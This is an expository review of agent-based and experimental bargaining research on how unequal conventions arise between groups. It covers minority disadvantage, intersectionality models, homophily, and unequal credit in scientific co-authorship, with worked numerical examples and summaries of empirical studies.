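The simulation has 100 agents, each using one of five rules for choosing how tough to be. Some always give way at once, some never do, and others adjust to what they have experienced. Everyone starts with between 5 and 20 units of wealth, and the rich get an extra 50. All agents pay a cost of living each round, and a copy of a randomly chosen survivor replaces any agent whose wealth falls below zero.

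At moderate costs of living, poor agents who always give way are the most likely to survive, because they earn a small but steady income. Poor agents who bargain hard can run out of money before tough bargaining earns them more. Rich agents can survive these losses, so tough strategies remain common among them. By the end of the simulation, the average gap in wealth between rich and poor grew from 50 to 85, and the rich became tougher bargainers on average.

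Bargainers' experience can also mislead them. An agent who outlasts an opponent learns exactly how tough the opponent was, but an agent who gives way first learns only that the opponent was tougher. Klein and colleagues found that agents who always tried to maximise their expected payoff did worse than similar agents who refused to give way in a random tenth of their bargains, because the refusals taught the second group more about their opponents. Klein and Marx, in *Poor Rationality. How Inequality Emerges as a Self-sustaining Equilibrium in Bargaining*, likewise argue that poorer agents misjudge what they could gain from riskier strategies.

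These rich and poor agents don't follow a discriminatory convention, because no agent chooses a strategy according to whether its partner is rich. Wealth affects how many failed bargains an agent can survive, but not what it receives from each one. The rich may not end up with a larger share of the total, even though the gap grows. They start with about five times as much as the poor, and this ratio would fall if the poor ended with more than about 21 units each.

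### Why deliberate resistance can fail a large group

Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, explain how inequality can last even when neither side has a better outside option. They think people end such conventions through deliberate action, rather than through the random errors that models usually assume. Black passengers who sat at the front of a segregated bus and workers who went on strike were acting in a way that would benefit their group if enough others did the same.

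In their game, a rich person and a poor person must agree on a contract, or both get nothing. Suppose that an equal contract gives each of them 50, while an unequal one gives 30 to the poor person and 70 to the rich person. Under the unequal convention, a rich person does better to accept equal contracts once a share *p* of the poor insists on them, where

50*p* > 70(1 − *p*), or *p* > 7/12

The same reasoning gives the size of the deviation needed for each change.

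| Change | Who deviates | Share of that group needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal to equal | Poor people | 58% |
| Unequal to equal | Rich people | 38% |
| Equal to unequal | Rich people | 63% |
| Equal to unequal | Poor people | 42% |

If deviations are random and the groups are the same size, either convention ends most easily through mistakes by the people who will lose from the change. The unequal convention ends when 38 percent of the rich deviate, and the equal one when 42 percent of the poor do. Equality therefore lasts longer, as Axtell and colleagues also reported for their game.

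Hwang and colleagues instead assume that people deviate mainly in the direction that would help their group. In the extreme case, only the poor can end the unequal convention and only the rich can end the equal one. With 20 people in each group, it takes 12 poor people to end the unequal convention and 13 rich people to end the equal one, so equality still has a slight advantage. With 40 poor people, it takes 24 of them to end the unequal convention but still only 13 rich people to end the equal one, so the unequal convention lasts longer. With these payoffs, this happens once the poor outnumber the rich by more than about 7 percent.

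The larger group is at a disadvantage because its members decide independently whether to resist. If each person resists 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least 58 percent resist at once is about 1 in 117 in a group of five and about 1 in 6,800 in a group of ten. Free-riding, in which people leave the effort to others, is not the cause. But the result depends on members being unorganised, and unions and protest movements exist partly to make people act together.

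The unequal convention can last even if it wastes resources. If it gave the poor person 20 and the rich person 60, the total would be a fifth less than the equal contract produces. In the extreme case, the unequal convention would still outlast equality if the poor outnumbered the rich by about a third.

Experiments offer some support for deliberate deviation. Hwang and colleagues cite Lim and Neary, who found that people departed from their best reply about 2 percent of the time when it was also their preferred option, and about 21 percent of the time when it was not. This suggests that people tend to deviate towards what they prefer, but not that they do so to benefit their group.

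The cultural Red King effect usually puts small groups at a disadvantage while a convention is forming. Once the convention exists, small groups have an advantage because they are more likely to produce enough simultaneous resistance to change it. A small elite may benefit from this even if its size did not help it gain power.

Hwang and colleagues deliberately leave out violence and state punishment, although they use segregation in the American South as an example. If a Black passenger who refuses to move risks arrest and a white passenger does not, a failed bargain is much worse for the Black passenger. The threat point in Nash's theory fits this situation better than a game in which both sides get nothing if they fail to agree.

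### Inequality through specialisation

Henrich and Boyd (2008), in *Division of Labor, Economic Specialization, and the Evolution of Social Stratification*, also explain inequality without coercion or differences in power. They argue that people in a poorer group don't copy a richer group's methods because they tend to imitate the most successful members of their own group. A skill can therefore spread within one group even if another group earns more from a different skill.

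In their model, two people with different skills produce a surplus *G*. The one with the more rewarding skill gets a share *γ* of it, and two people with the same skill produce no surplus. In the main version, everyone trades with someone from the other group. Stable inequality between the groups arises when

*Gβγ*(1 − *γ*) > 2*m*

Here *β* measures how strongly differences in earnings affect whom people copy, and 2*m* is the chance that a learner copies from the other group. If *G* is 50, *γ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.01, the left side is 0.105. The groups then specialise if learners copy from the other group less than about a tenth of the time. With more copying between groups, both end up with the same combination of skills and the same average income.

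A more equal division of the surplus makes specialisation easier to sustain, because more people are tempted to leave the worse-paid skill when it pays very little. If the better-paid skill earned 90 percent of the surplus instead of 70, the limit on learning between groups would fall from 10.5 to 4.5 percent.

The poorer group can gain from this arrangement, as the disadvantaged partner did in the household game. When the groups don't learn from each other, each member of the poorer group gets 15 from the surplus and each member of the richer group gets 35. When both groups have the same mix of skills, everyone averages only 10.5, because many partners have the same skill and produce no surplus. Henrich and Boyd suggest that societies with some forms of unequal specialisation might therefore outcompete more equal ones. In the conventions that Hwang and colleagues study, the poor would be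 better off under the available equal contract, so a gain from specialisation can't explain why they accept less.

These accounts also disagree about whether contact between groups reduces inequality. In Henrich and Boyd's account, inequality disappears when enough people learn skills from the other group or move into it. In LaCroix and O'Connor's, when people meet more members of the other group before settling down with a partner, the advantage of that group's few powerful members can spread to the rest of the group. Contact may therefore reduce inequality when it lets people learn better-paid skills, but increase it when it mainly teaches them to expect tough bargaining.

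## What happens with several identities, or when people mostly meet their own group?

The models so far give each person one tag, but in real life a bargaining partner may react to a person's gender, race, or the combination of the two. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described a court case in which Black women at General Motors complained of "last hired, first fired" discrimination. The court found no sex discrimination, because the company had hired and kept white women, and it would not treat Black women as a separate class from Black men. Intersectionality theory, which came out of Black feminist writing, studies disadvantages that people miss when they look at gender or race alone.

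In *The Emergence of Intersectional Disadvantage*, O'Connor, Bright and Bruner (2018) ask whether bargaining between otherwise identical people could produce intersectional disadvantage. They divide a population by gender and by race, with men and white people in the majority, and assume the two divisions are independent. The labels only help readers keep track of the groups, since nothing else about gender or race enters the model.

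### A minority within a minority

Suppose that 90 percent of people are men, 90 percent are white, and everyone meets at random.

| Group | People per 1,000 | Encounters outside own group | Encounters with white men, for each one a white man has with this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 810 | 19% | – |
| White women | 90 | 91% | 9 |
| Black men | 90 | 91% | 9 |
| Black women | 10 | 99% | 81 |

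Black women are a tenth of all women but a hundredth of the population. In 1,000 encounters, a Black woman meets about 810 white men, and a white man meets about 10 Black women. If people treat each of the four groups differently, a Black woman therefore learns how white men bargain 81 times as fast as a white man learns how Black women bargain. By the cultural Red King effect, this difference in speed usually puts her at a disadvantage when the low claim is 40 and the high claim is 60, the values used here.

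O'Connor and her colleagues built three versions of the model, each giving the combination of identities a larger role. In the minimal version, people bargain at work, where only race affects their claims, and in the marketplace, where only gender does. They copy successful people of their own race at work and of their own gender in the marketplace. When the majorities were largest, white men claimed High in both places in about 45 percent of runs, and Black women did so in 11 percent. These figures are almost exactly the squares of two-thirds and one-third, the chances worked out earlier for a very slow and a very fast group. The two disadvantages occur side by side, and the researchers accept that this is arguably not an intersectional effect.

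The moderate version changes only whom people copy. A white man in the market copies only other white men, but his claims still depend only on his partner's gender. White men claimed High in both places in 76 percent of runs, while Black women did so in 1.5 percent. In the strong version, people bargain in one place, and both whom they copy and what they claim depend on combined race and gender. With majorities of 90 percent, white men claimed High in 90 percent of their encounters with other groups, and Black women did so in 9 percent.

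The paper attributes the jump in the moderate version to a wider gap in learning speed, but that can't fully explain it. In the market, a Black woman meets men just as often as a white woman does, no matter whom she copies. If every starting share is equally likely, even a group that learns extremely slowly gets the larger share in one place only two-thirds of the time, so it could hardly get it in both places 76 percent of the time.

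The random starting points probably matter too. In the strong version, a person needs a claim for each of four groups, which makes 16 possible strategies. If all mixtures of these strategies are equally likely, the share of white men who start out claiming High against any one group is usually close to half. The other group does better to give way when that share is above one third, which happens about 91 percent of the time. This figure is close to the simulated result for white men, so some of the increase from one version to the next may come from how the simulations start rather than from stronger identities.

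### Is the disadvantage more than the sum of two?

Theorists of intersectionality often claim that disadvantages are "non-additive", meaning that a person in two disadvantaged groups fares worse than would be expected from the two disadvantages taken separately. Testing this claim requires a way to calculate that expectation. O'Connor and colleagues propose two, both based on an employer who discriminates against Black applicants with one probability and against women with another.

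In one model of additive disadvantage, the employer notices either race or gender, at random. A Black woman's risk of discrimination then lies between the risk based on race and the risk based on gender, so her disadvantage is non-additive if her actual risk is higher than both. In the other model, the employer considers both and turns her down if either leads to discrimination. If each has a 20 percent chance of doing so, her risk is 36 percent, and her disadvantage is non-additive only if her actual risk is higher than that.

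All versions of the model meet the easier standard unless the groups are equal in size and power, including the minimal version, in which nothing connects the two disadvantages. At the extreme, a Black woman in the minimal version has a two-thirds chance of having to claim Low both in the market and at work. A white woman's chance is two-thirds in the market and one-third at work, which averages to one half. Meeting the easier standard therefore shows little more than that two disadvantages are worse than one.

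Some settings also meet the stricter standard. In one, Black people are a 10 percent minority at work, and men have a fallback of 39 out of 100 when they bargain with women at home. The rates of discrimination were 30 percent for women and 55 percent for Black people. Together these predict a rate of 69 percent for Black women, and the simulated rate was 75 percent. Neither standard applies to wage differences, because they aren't probabilities, so much of the existing evidence on pay can't be tested this way.

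Power alone can have a similar effect. In another simulation, the four groups are equally large, but white men have a fallback of 30 and Black women have none. When white women and Black men also have none, all three groups do equally badly. As the fallback of white women and Black men rises to 25, they do better, but Black women end up claiming High only about 1 percent of the time. A person with a fallback of 25 can keep claiming High until 57 percent of opponents do the same, compared with 33 percent for someone without a fallback, so Black women now face three groups that can hold out for High. Overall figures for women and for Black people could improve while Black women's position got worse.

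These results depend on whether people react to a partner's combination of identities. *Race, Sexual Orientation, and Intersectionality in Distributive Negotiation Outcomes for Men* reports a field experiment in which researchers sent 3,000 messages from fictitious men to people selling used cars on Craigslist. The men were Black, East Asian or white, and gay or straight. They compared several theories, including "double jeopardy", which predicts that gay Black men will get worse deals than straight Black men. Erika Kirgios, one of the researchers, explains in Chicago Booth's *How Your Identity Might Shape Your Next Negotiation* that gay Black men would face the stereotypes of both groups. The bargaining models also predict the worst deals for people in two minorities, but in the models this result comes from group size or power, not stereotypes. An experiment like this can test how sellers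 treat a stranger, but a one-off car sale gives people little chance to learn a convention.

### Do the models capture intersectionality?

Many theorists use intersectionality to mean more than membership of two categories. McCall (2005), in *The Complexity of Intersectionality*, defines it as the relationships among many dimensions of social relations and identity formation. *The Architecture of Hierarchy* (2026) describes race, gender, class and citizenship as interlocking structures that researchers can't analyse one at a time. It also argues that concentrated wealth helps dominant groups to divide the people below them. Agents in the bargaining models can't do this because each adjusts only its own claims. A model that combines two labels and counts the members of each group leaves out the history and institutions that these theorists think produce a Black woman's social position.

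O'Connor and colleagues reply that their models contribute to one branch of the field, experimental and large-scale sociological work, and should accompany detailed studies of particular places. They also defend the models' simplicity as a way to avoid circular explanation. The philosopher Tommy Curry has accused intersectional theorists of writing a group's supposed behaviour into their definition of the group and then presenting it as a finding. In the models, all groups have the same preferences and abilities, so the disadvantage cannot come from how Black women are described.

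This answers Curry's charge about the character of the groups. However, the modellers still decide whether people copy only those who share both their race and their gender, and whether partners react to the combination. These decisions distinguish the minimal version from the other two, so we can't use the models to learn how intersectional a real workplace is.

O'Connor and colleagues go further and suggest that intersectionality theory could have a problem if their predictions failed. That depends on what the theory claims. The philosophers Gasdaglis and Madva list uses of "intersectionality" that range from the nature of oppression to the limits of antidiscrimination law and methods in social science, and they worry about reading it as a general hypothesis in any one of these areas. A failed prediction about bargaining would count against the model's account of bargaining, but most of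 the other claims could still hold.

### Meeting mostly one's own group

In all of these models, people meet at random. *The Role of Network Structure and Initial Group Norm Distributions* (2019) defines homophily as the tendency to connect and interact with similar people, and cites evidence of it in school friendships, scientific collaborations and online communication. Homophily may also develop through bargaining, as when scientists learn to avoid collaborators who treat them unfairly.

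To see the effect of homophily, suppose members of a 10 percent minority already get 30 and majority members get 70 when they bargain with each other, while everyone gets 50 within their own group. Each person bargains once per period and remembers the last 20 claims by members of the other group. Some encounters are reserved for people's own group, and the rest are random.

| Encounters reserved for own group | Minority's average payoff | Majority's average payoff | Periods for a minority member to replace 20 memories | Periods for a majority member |
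|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 52 | 22 | 200 |
| Half | 41 | 51 | 44 | 400 |
| Nine in ten | 48.2 | 50.2 | 222 | 2,000 |

Homophily reduces the average gap between the groups from 20 to 2, but they still split every bargain with each other 30 to 70. Agents base their claims on the encounters they remember with the other group, however old, so meeting less often gives them no reason to change those claims.

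It also makes the rule slower to change. If minority members began to insist on 50, a majority member would need ten times as long to fill her memory with the new claims. An unfair rule would take longer to form for the same reason, though the minority would still learn nine times as fast as the majority.

The averages weight every encounter equally. If members of the majority own most of the firms, a minority member may spend nearly all her time among people who treat her fairly and still lose out in the one bargain that sets her wage.

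Homophily can also determine whom people copy, which may speed up change inside a group. The 2019 paper cites a controlled experiment in which more homophilous networks led more people to adopt a new health behaviour, especially when the networks were also more clustered. A habit of either refusing or accepting low offers might spread in the same way.

### Bargaining with neighbours

In a city or a large company, people may deal only with those nearby. In *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices*, Poza, Santos and colleagues (2011) placed 100 agents at random on a ten-by-ten grid whose opposite edges join up. Half the agents had one tag and half had the other, and each agent bargained only with its eight neighbours. The agents remembered ten claims for each tag. They chose their own claim at random 1 percent of the time and otherwise followed the cruder reply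 rule described earlier.

In 81 percent of 10,000 runs, the whole grid settled into one of the patterns known from random mixing, including classes. In about 8 percent, chance had separated some agents who would otherwise have shared a convention, and the separate clusters settled on different ones. In most of the remaining runs, agents with the same tag formed districts that were connected but behaved differently. One district might split evenly while the next stayed in the fractious state.

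A district can last because the agents on its border interact mostly with others in their own district. For example, a border agent might have four neighbours of her own tag, three who always claim Medium and one, in the next district, who always claims High. Of the ten claims she remembers, seven or eight are Medium on average, and Highs outnumber Mediums only about 2 percent of the time. She therefore nearly always claims Medium, so High rarely spreads through her to the rest of her district.

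To check this explanation, Poza and colleagues used an algorithm that divides a network into communities by removing the links between them. They found that 92 percent of agents either behaved like the rest of their community or stood at its border. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because border agents counted as explained however they behaved, and the communities averaged at most about eight members. The check also covered only bargaining between agents with the same tag, so it gives little evidence that a connected city would have one district where greens exploit yellows and another where the two split evenly. Separate clusters can differ in this way.

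Bargaining with neighbours does not reliably protect equal splits. Without tags, populations in such models tend to reach equality, as in a 1999 model by Jason Alexander and Brian Skyrms. On the tagged grid, a district that splits evenly and a fractious one can persist side by side. Some layouts even allow a stable unequal rule among agents with the same tag. In a four-by-four example, agents in one column claim High and those in the next claim Low, so an agent's position acts as a second tag. In separate simulations, Hannah Rubin and O'Connor found that minorities can still be at a disadvantage when people bargain only with their contacts in a network.

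## Can the models account for unequal credit in scientific collaboration?

Two researchers who write a paper together earn credit that neither would have earned alone, but they have to agree on how to divide the work and whose name comes first. Rubin and O'Connor (2018), in *Discrimination and Collaboration in Science*, model this as a demand game in which each researcher claims an author position relative to the work they do. A researcher who does most of the work and asks to be first author claims Medium. One who does most of the work and accepts second place claims Low, and one who does little and insists on first place claims High. If both claim High, the collaboration fails and neither gets any credit.

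The comparison fits some kinds of research better than others. The game has two players, while many fields rely on large teams. In the game, a failed project is also equally bad for both players, but a professor can often publish without a junior colleague who objects to the terms. And co-authors don't fully control the credit, because hiring and tenure committees decide for themselves who deserves it.

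### Newcomers who may learn to work alone

*Dynamics and Diversity in Epistemic Communities* (O'Connor and Bruner 2017) applies the cultural Red King effect to research communities. If women are a small minority of newcomers to a field and the possible claims are 40, 50 and 60, women are more likely than men to end up claiming Low (40).

Researchers in the model can also work alone, and Rubin and O'Connor report that minority members do so more often when they face discrimination. Suppose a paper written alone is worth 45 units of credit. A woman who expects 40 from a joint paper does better alone, and the man who would have received 60 loses a partner. If working alone brings only 30, she accepts the 40. This implies that minority members will avoid unfair collaborations in fields where one person can do the research, and accept them where the research requires a laboratory.

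### Choosing partners

Rubin and O'Connor place researchers on a network in which each link is a joint project. When the links are fixed, small minorities are again more likely to end up claiming Low, this time because each minority member has more projects with the other group. If ten majority and five minority researchers share ten mixed projects, majority members average one each and minority members two. For a researcher with one partner who claims at random, Low, Medium and High are equally likely to be the best reply. With two such partners, Low is the best reply to five of the nine possible combinations of their claims and High to only one, because Low succeeds with both partners whatever they claim.

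With claims of 10, 50 and 90, Medium is best in five of the nine combinations. Small minorities therefore move towards equal splits in that game, and Rubin and O'Connor found no counterpart to the Red Queen effect.

In a second model, researchers claim fixed shares of credit but can change partners. Majority members get 60 units of credit from a mixed project and minority members get 40, while everyone gets 50 from a project within their own group. Each researcher can handle only a few projects. Either partner can end a project, but both must agree to start one. At first people accept anyone, since some credit is better than none. Once minority members have no room for more projects, they replace majority partners with minority ones whenever they can, because they get more credit that way. Majority members would prefer to keep the mixed projects, but they can't, so they work with one another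 instead. At least 95 percent of projects ended up within groups, as long as the minority was large enough to supply the partners its members needed.

Almost nobody receives the smaller share once the groups have separated. Equal credit on published papers therefore doesn't rule out a discriminatory convention, because the people it would harm may have avoided the collaborations where it applies.

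Rubin and O'Connor also let claims and partners change together, starting with 100 researchers who had random claims and no partners. Most runs ended with partly separated groups, in which some majority members claimed High against the minority and others claimed Medium. Both claims persisted because researchers who claimed High tended to lose their minority partners and, with no one from that group left to respond to, never revised their claim.

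To measure separation, Rubin and O'Connor use

*I* = (*H* − *w*) / (1 − *w*)

where *H* is the share of a group's projects that are internal and *w* is the group's share of the population. The measure is 0 if people mix as they would by chance and 1 if the groups are completely separate. A group that makes up 30 percent of the population and has 65 percent of its projects internally scores 0.5. In one run where many majority members claimed High, separation was 0.49, and in another where most claimed Medium, it was 0.10. More discrimination generally meant more separation, but runs with similar levels of discrimination varied widely.

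### When does separation harm research?

A community can contain many viewpoints even if its teams don't. Rubin and O'Connor consider a case in which one group discovers A, another discovers B, and anyone who has read both papers can conclude C. Separate teams would do no harm in this case, except that A and B may each be too minor to publish alone, and information spreads more slowly through separated networks.

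Mixed teams may also reason differently. Rubin and O'Connor cite research in which racially diverse juries shared more information, though a jury's task is very different from a laboratory's. Other studies find that diverse teams' papers attract more citations. This could be because the work is better, or because the authors belong to different circles and more people hear about the paper.

If mixed teams do produce more credit, the extra credit may keep the groups collaborating. A minority member who could get half of a project worth 100 within her own group would prefer 40 percent of a mixed project only if it were worth more than 125. If she got 30 percent, it would have to be worth more than 167.

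Differences in seniority can have the same effect. Suppose that two established researchers produce work worth 150, a mixed pair produces 140 and two junior researchers produce 100. If the established partner takes 60 percent of a mixed project, he gets 84 and the junior partner gets 56, compared with the 75 and 50 they would get by splitting a project equally with a peer. Both therefore prefer the mixed project, despite the unequal split. Rubin and O'Connor compare this arrangement to collaborations between professors and graduate students. If two established researchers could produce 180 and a mixed pair only 130, the established researchers would refuse to work with juniors even on these terms.

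### Can rewards for mixed teams backfire?

In the working paper *Promoting Diverse Collaborations*, Schneider, Rubin and O'Connor (2017) studied what happens when funders reward mixed teams. They used the model in which claims and partners both change, and multiplied the credit from mixed projects by factors from 0.5 to 2. Higher rewards led to more mixed projects, and eventually to more than chance would produce. The proportion of mixed projects in which a majority member claimed High rose only slightly, but the number of such projects rose steeply because there were many more mixed projects overall.

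For example, two researchers from different groups each get 50 units of credit from projects within their own group. A funder then makes mixed projects worth 150, and the two start one in which the majority member gets 60% of the credit. He now gets 90 and the minority member gets 60. Both are better off, but the gap between them has grown from 0 to 30. If the reward ends, the minority member has reason to return to her own group, while the majority member keeps the extra credit he has gained.

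Schneider and colleagues also ran the model on a community where discrimination was already more common at the start. Majority members initially had a 45 percent chance of claiming High against the minority, rather than a one-in-three chance, and the groups were already partly separate. Under these conditions, larger rewards increased both the number and the proportion of unfair projects.

A small reward worked differently because the minority member could still do better by leaving an unfair partner for someone in her own group. When mixed projects were worth 12.5 percent more, a fair one gave each partner about 56, but an unfair one gave her only 45. The proportion of unfair projects fell at this reward, although their number still rose. With a 60–40 split, she benefits from leaving as long as the reward is below 25 percent. A funder would need to know how unfair the usual split is to find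 that limit.

Some schemes instead give researchers extra time, such as relief from teaching, that they can use only for a mixed project. A minority member then accepts an unfair share because her alternative is no project at all. Recruiting more minority researchers doesn't change an established rule in the model either, because the recruits meet the same High claims and learn the same reply.

Schneider and colleagues suggest combining such schemes with better standards for awarding credit, and don't conclude that funders should drop them. Separation can also do harm if other scientists look down on the subjects a minority studies. If the value of a project within the minority falls from 100 to below 80, an equal half is worth less than 40, so an unfair mixed project becomes the better choice.

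Their main example is child study, a field where women contributed heavily in the 1890s. Milicent Shinn trained a network of college-educated mothers and aunts to observe infants. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin dismissed this kind of work, arguing that only a psychologist could properly observe a child, and the field lost credibility over the next two decades. The bargaining model can show how such contempt affects people's choice of partners, but not why it arises.

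### Credit compared with work

Readers can't tell from author lists alone who did the work. *The Role of Gender in Scholarly Authorship* (West, Jacquet and colleagues, 2013), an analysis of more than eight million papers, found that men hold more of the prestigious first and last positions in certain fields. *Trends in diversity of scientific authorship by ethnicity, sex and age*, a 2026 study of an English biomedical research centre, also found more men among last authors. The last author is often the head of the laboratory, so these counts partly reflect who holds senior posts.

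*Women are credited less in science than men* (Ross, Glennon and colleagues, 2022) used university payroll records for 128,859 people in 9,778 research teams to find those who worked on a project but did not appear on its papers. Women made up 48 percent of the workforce but only 35 percent of the authors, partly because they held more junior jobs. After controls for team, job title and days worked, women were still 13 percent less likely to appear on any given article and 58 percent less likely to appear on a patent. The absolute gaps were below one percentage point, because most team members appear on few of their team's publications. The controls don't measure whether two people who worked the same number of days contributed equally.

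Data on research hours come closer to measuring a Low claim, which is less credit for the same work. In *Time-to-Credit Gender Inequities of First-Year PhD Students in the Biological Sciences*, Feldon, Peugh and colleagues (2017) found that women logged significantly more research hours than men, and that men were 15 percent more likely to be authors of journal articles per 100 hours worked. But only 64 of the 303 respondents reported being an author of a published article, according to *Correction for Time-to-Credit Gender Inequities of First-Year PhD Students* (2017).

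A convention favouring men could produce these gaps, and so could supervisors who underrate women's work. The survey by Ross and colleagues offers some support for the second explanation. Among scientists who explained why they had been left off a paper, 49 percent of women and 39 percent of men said that others had underestimated their contribution. A convention alone could produce the gaps without anyone misjudging the work. Respondents also said that senior researchers often set the rules for authorship, whereas in the models two people make claims against each other. One woman recalled senior authors shaming her in front of the group for asking for recognition. Her account fits a convention that penalises high claims, but it fits abuse of power equally well.

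Ross and colleagues found no significant gender gap on uncited articles, but a gap of about 20 percent on those with 25 citations. The basic demand game doesn't predict this, because making a paper more valuable multiplies every payoff equally and leaves the best claim unchanged. Biased evaluation could explain it if teams are especially reluctant to credit women for important work. The pattern could also arise if scientists cite papers less when women are among the authors.

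Papers whose authors declare equal contributions allow a simpler comparison. *Gender inequalities among authors who contributed equally* (Broderick and Casadevall, 2019) examined 2,898 papers with shared first authorship. When a man and a woman shared it, the man's name came first more often, though the difference shrank between 1995 and 2017. Random or alphabetical ordering would not produce this pattern, but a convention that men go first could, and so could a senior author who valued the man's work more.

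Bargaining seems less relevant to people who help with a paper but are not authors, since they have little to withhold once they have done the work. *Attribution of credit in acknowledgements*, a 2026 study of medical systematic reviews, found that authors had left some contributors' names out of the acknowledgements, particularly those of non-White scientists.

### Credit that outsiders assign

Economists usually list authors alphabetically, so they can't bargain over whose name comes first. Sarsons and colleagues studied economists who came up for tenure at 35 American universities between 1985 and 2014. *Gender gap in faculty promotion* summarises their findings: an additional co-authored paper was associated with a 7.4 percent increase in the probability of tenure for men and 4.7 percent for women. The gap was smaller when women wrote with other women. Men and women who mostly wrote alone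 had similar tenure rates. Even if women did more than their share of the joint work, that wouldn't explain why committees gave them less credit for it. Biased evaluation fits this evidence better than a convention between co-authors does.

Rubin and O'Connor point out that the partner-choice model still applies. If women get less credit for joint papers with men, whatever the cause, they have reason to work with other women. We therefore can't tell from separation whether co-authors or committees caused the unequal credit. Separation may also arise because people prefer to work with others like themselves.

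Newer evidence on pay is less clear-cut. *Gender gap in returns to publications* (Śpiewanowski, Stetsyuk and Talavera, 2026) linked the salaries and publications of about 32,700 faculty members at American public universities. Ten percent more research output was associated with about 1.65 percent more salary, with no robust difference between men and women. Returns to co-authored papers were also statistically similar for men and women. But women gained more than men from papers they wrote alone, while men gained more from a larger network of co-authors.

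The advantage for solo papers fits both explanations, because a solo author has no partner to bargain with and evaluators know who did the work. The similar returns to joint papers are evidence against a general penalty when pay is set, at least in these universities. They are weak evidence about unfair splits within teams, since a salary study can't count papers that omitted a woman's name or measure how much work she did on papers that included it.

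Gender gaps also occur where co-authors don't bargain. *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review*, a 2026 analysis of articles in the PubMed database, found that the median review took 7.4 percent longer when the first author was a woman, and 14.6 percent longer when the corresponding author was also a woman. The differences remained after controls, though review times may include the time authors spend on revisions.

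### Do the models predict anything new?

O'Connor told Nautilus that she became interested in modelling academia partly because of West and colleagues' findings on author positions, and evidence that women collaborate less than men, and more often with other women. The models reproduce both patterns, but O'Connor knew of them beforehand, so this isn't an independent test.

The prediction that people who face discrimination will work alone more often does not fit all the evidence. West and colleagues found that women were significantly underrepresented on single-authored papers. A total across all fields could hide the predicted pattern in some of them, and scientists who need a laboratory may be unable to work alone.

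The cultural Red King effect also implies that women should usually do worse where they are scarcer. In the data of Śpiewanowski and colleagues, women get a significantly lower salary return to publications than men in only one broad field, medical and health sciences, where their return is about 10.7 percent lower. The sample's figures imply that women hold about 38 percent of faculty posts in that field, compared with roughly 20 percent in the natural sciences and 15 percent in engineering. This is the opposite of what the effect suggests, though salaries are only an indirect measure of how co-authors divide credit.

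## Do people in the laboratory divide unequally by arbitrary labels?

In a laboratory, researchers can assign labels at random and so isolate the effect of a label. Records of credit and pay don't allow this, because men and women in science also differ in seniority and field. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, randomly labelled players of a hawk–dove game. They recruited 640 people, mostly students at the University of Sydney, for 32 sessions of 16 to 26 players. When a hawk met a dove, the hawk got 2 Australian dollars and the dove got nothing. Two doves got 1 dollar each, and two hawks lost 2 dollars each. Players kept their total winnings, with a guaranteed minimum of 10 dollars.

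### Blue players and red players

In 24 of the sessions, an instructor shuffled a pack of blue and red cards in front of everyone, and each player picked one. In every round, a computer showed the players their opponent's colour and nothing else about them. Nobody met the same opponent twice in a row, and half of all meetings were between players of different colours. After each round, everyone saw how often players of each colour had played hawk and how much they were earning on average.

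Sixteen of these sessions began with 32 rounds of the hawk–dove game. In 15 of them, one colour came to play hawk against the other significantly more often than the reverse, and on average this pattern had settled by round 16. The favoured colour was blue in nine sessions and red in six, so neither had a clear built-in advantage. Over all 32 rounds, the favoured colour played hawk in 62 percent of meetings between the two colours, and the other colour did so in 26 percent.

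The statistical test was somewhat lenient. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis took whichever colour was ahead in the last five rounds and tested whether its lead was significant at the 5 percent level. This method would detect a convention where none existed about one time in ten even if all choices were independent, and more often if a few players kept repeating the same choice. But false positives could hardly account for 15 of the 16 sessions.

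The players then moved on to a second game, which added a third choice, cooperation, that they knew only by a number. Two cooperators got 3 each, more than two doves did. But a hawk got 4 against a cooperator, who lost 1, so cooperation isn't an equilibrium. The table shows the last 11 rounds of this game, first for the 16 colour sessions in which a convention had formed and then for the other eight.

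| Who met | One hawk, one dove | Two hawks | Two cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured and disadvantaged colour | 81% | 8% | 0.5% |
| Two favoured players | 9% | 51% | 4% |
| Two disadvantaged players | 3.5% | 2% | 90% |
| Any two players, no convention | 6% | 22% | 8% |

The disadvantaged players kept giving way to the other colour but cooperated with one another. When the two colours met, the disadvantaged player earned about 40 cents and the favoured player nearly $1.40. Yet over all meetings in the second game, the disadvantaged players averaged about 70 cents a round, only slightly less than the favoured players' 77 or so, because the favoured players fought one another so often.

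The order of the games mattered. A colour convention formed in only one of the eight colour sessions that began with the cooperative option. When the experimenters then removed that option, four of the eight sessions developed one. The cooperative option, which was good for both sides, seems to have hindered new conventions from forming, but it did not end conventions that had already formed.

Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis inferred from the players' choices, without asking them, whether they thought the result was fair. They drew on Hume's idea that people come to see an established convention as just. Favoured players may have felt entitled to more than an equal share, even from each other, while disadvantaged players did not. Among players who predicted that their opponent would cooperate, 98 percent of the disadvantaged cooperated too, compared with 5 percent of the favoured. But a player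 who expects cooperation earns 4 by playing hawk and 3 by cooperating, so greed explains the favoured players' choices just as well. The disadvantaged players' restraint is harder to explain. The economists suggest that sharing a bad position may have made them think of themselves as a group.

### Being outnumbered

Mohseni and colleagues tested the cultural Red King effect, in which a small group does worse because its members learn about the large group faster than the large group's members learn about them. They ran 14 sessions with 112 people in total, ten on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and four in a laboratory at the University of California, Irvine. Each session had six people in a majority and two in a minority, and people bargained only with members of the other group. Over 100 rounds, minority members bargained in every round and majority members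 in about 33. Players could claim 4 or 6 dollars out of 10. Everyone received 7 dollars plus their average winnings from five randomly chosen rounds.

In the last 20 rounds, minority members made the low claim 69 percent of the time and majority members 50 percent. The paper states that the minority earned less but doesn't give the amount, which we can work out from the claims. Two players earn different amounts only if one claims 4 and the other 6, and the difference is then 2 dollars. The gap of 19 percentage points therefore means that minority members earned about 38 cents less per bargain on average.

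A t-test, which compares the gap with its variation between sessions, gave a *p*-value of 0.04, meaning that a gap this large would appear about 4 percent of the time if group size made no difference. The gap had been only 2 points in the first 20 rounds, which is consistent with people learning the behavior over time.

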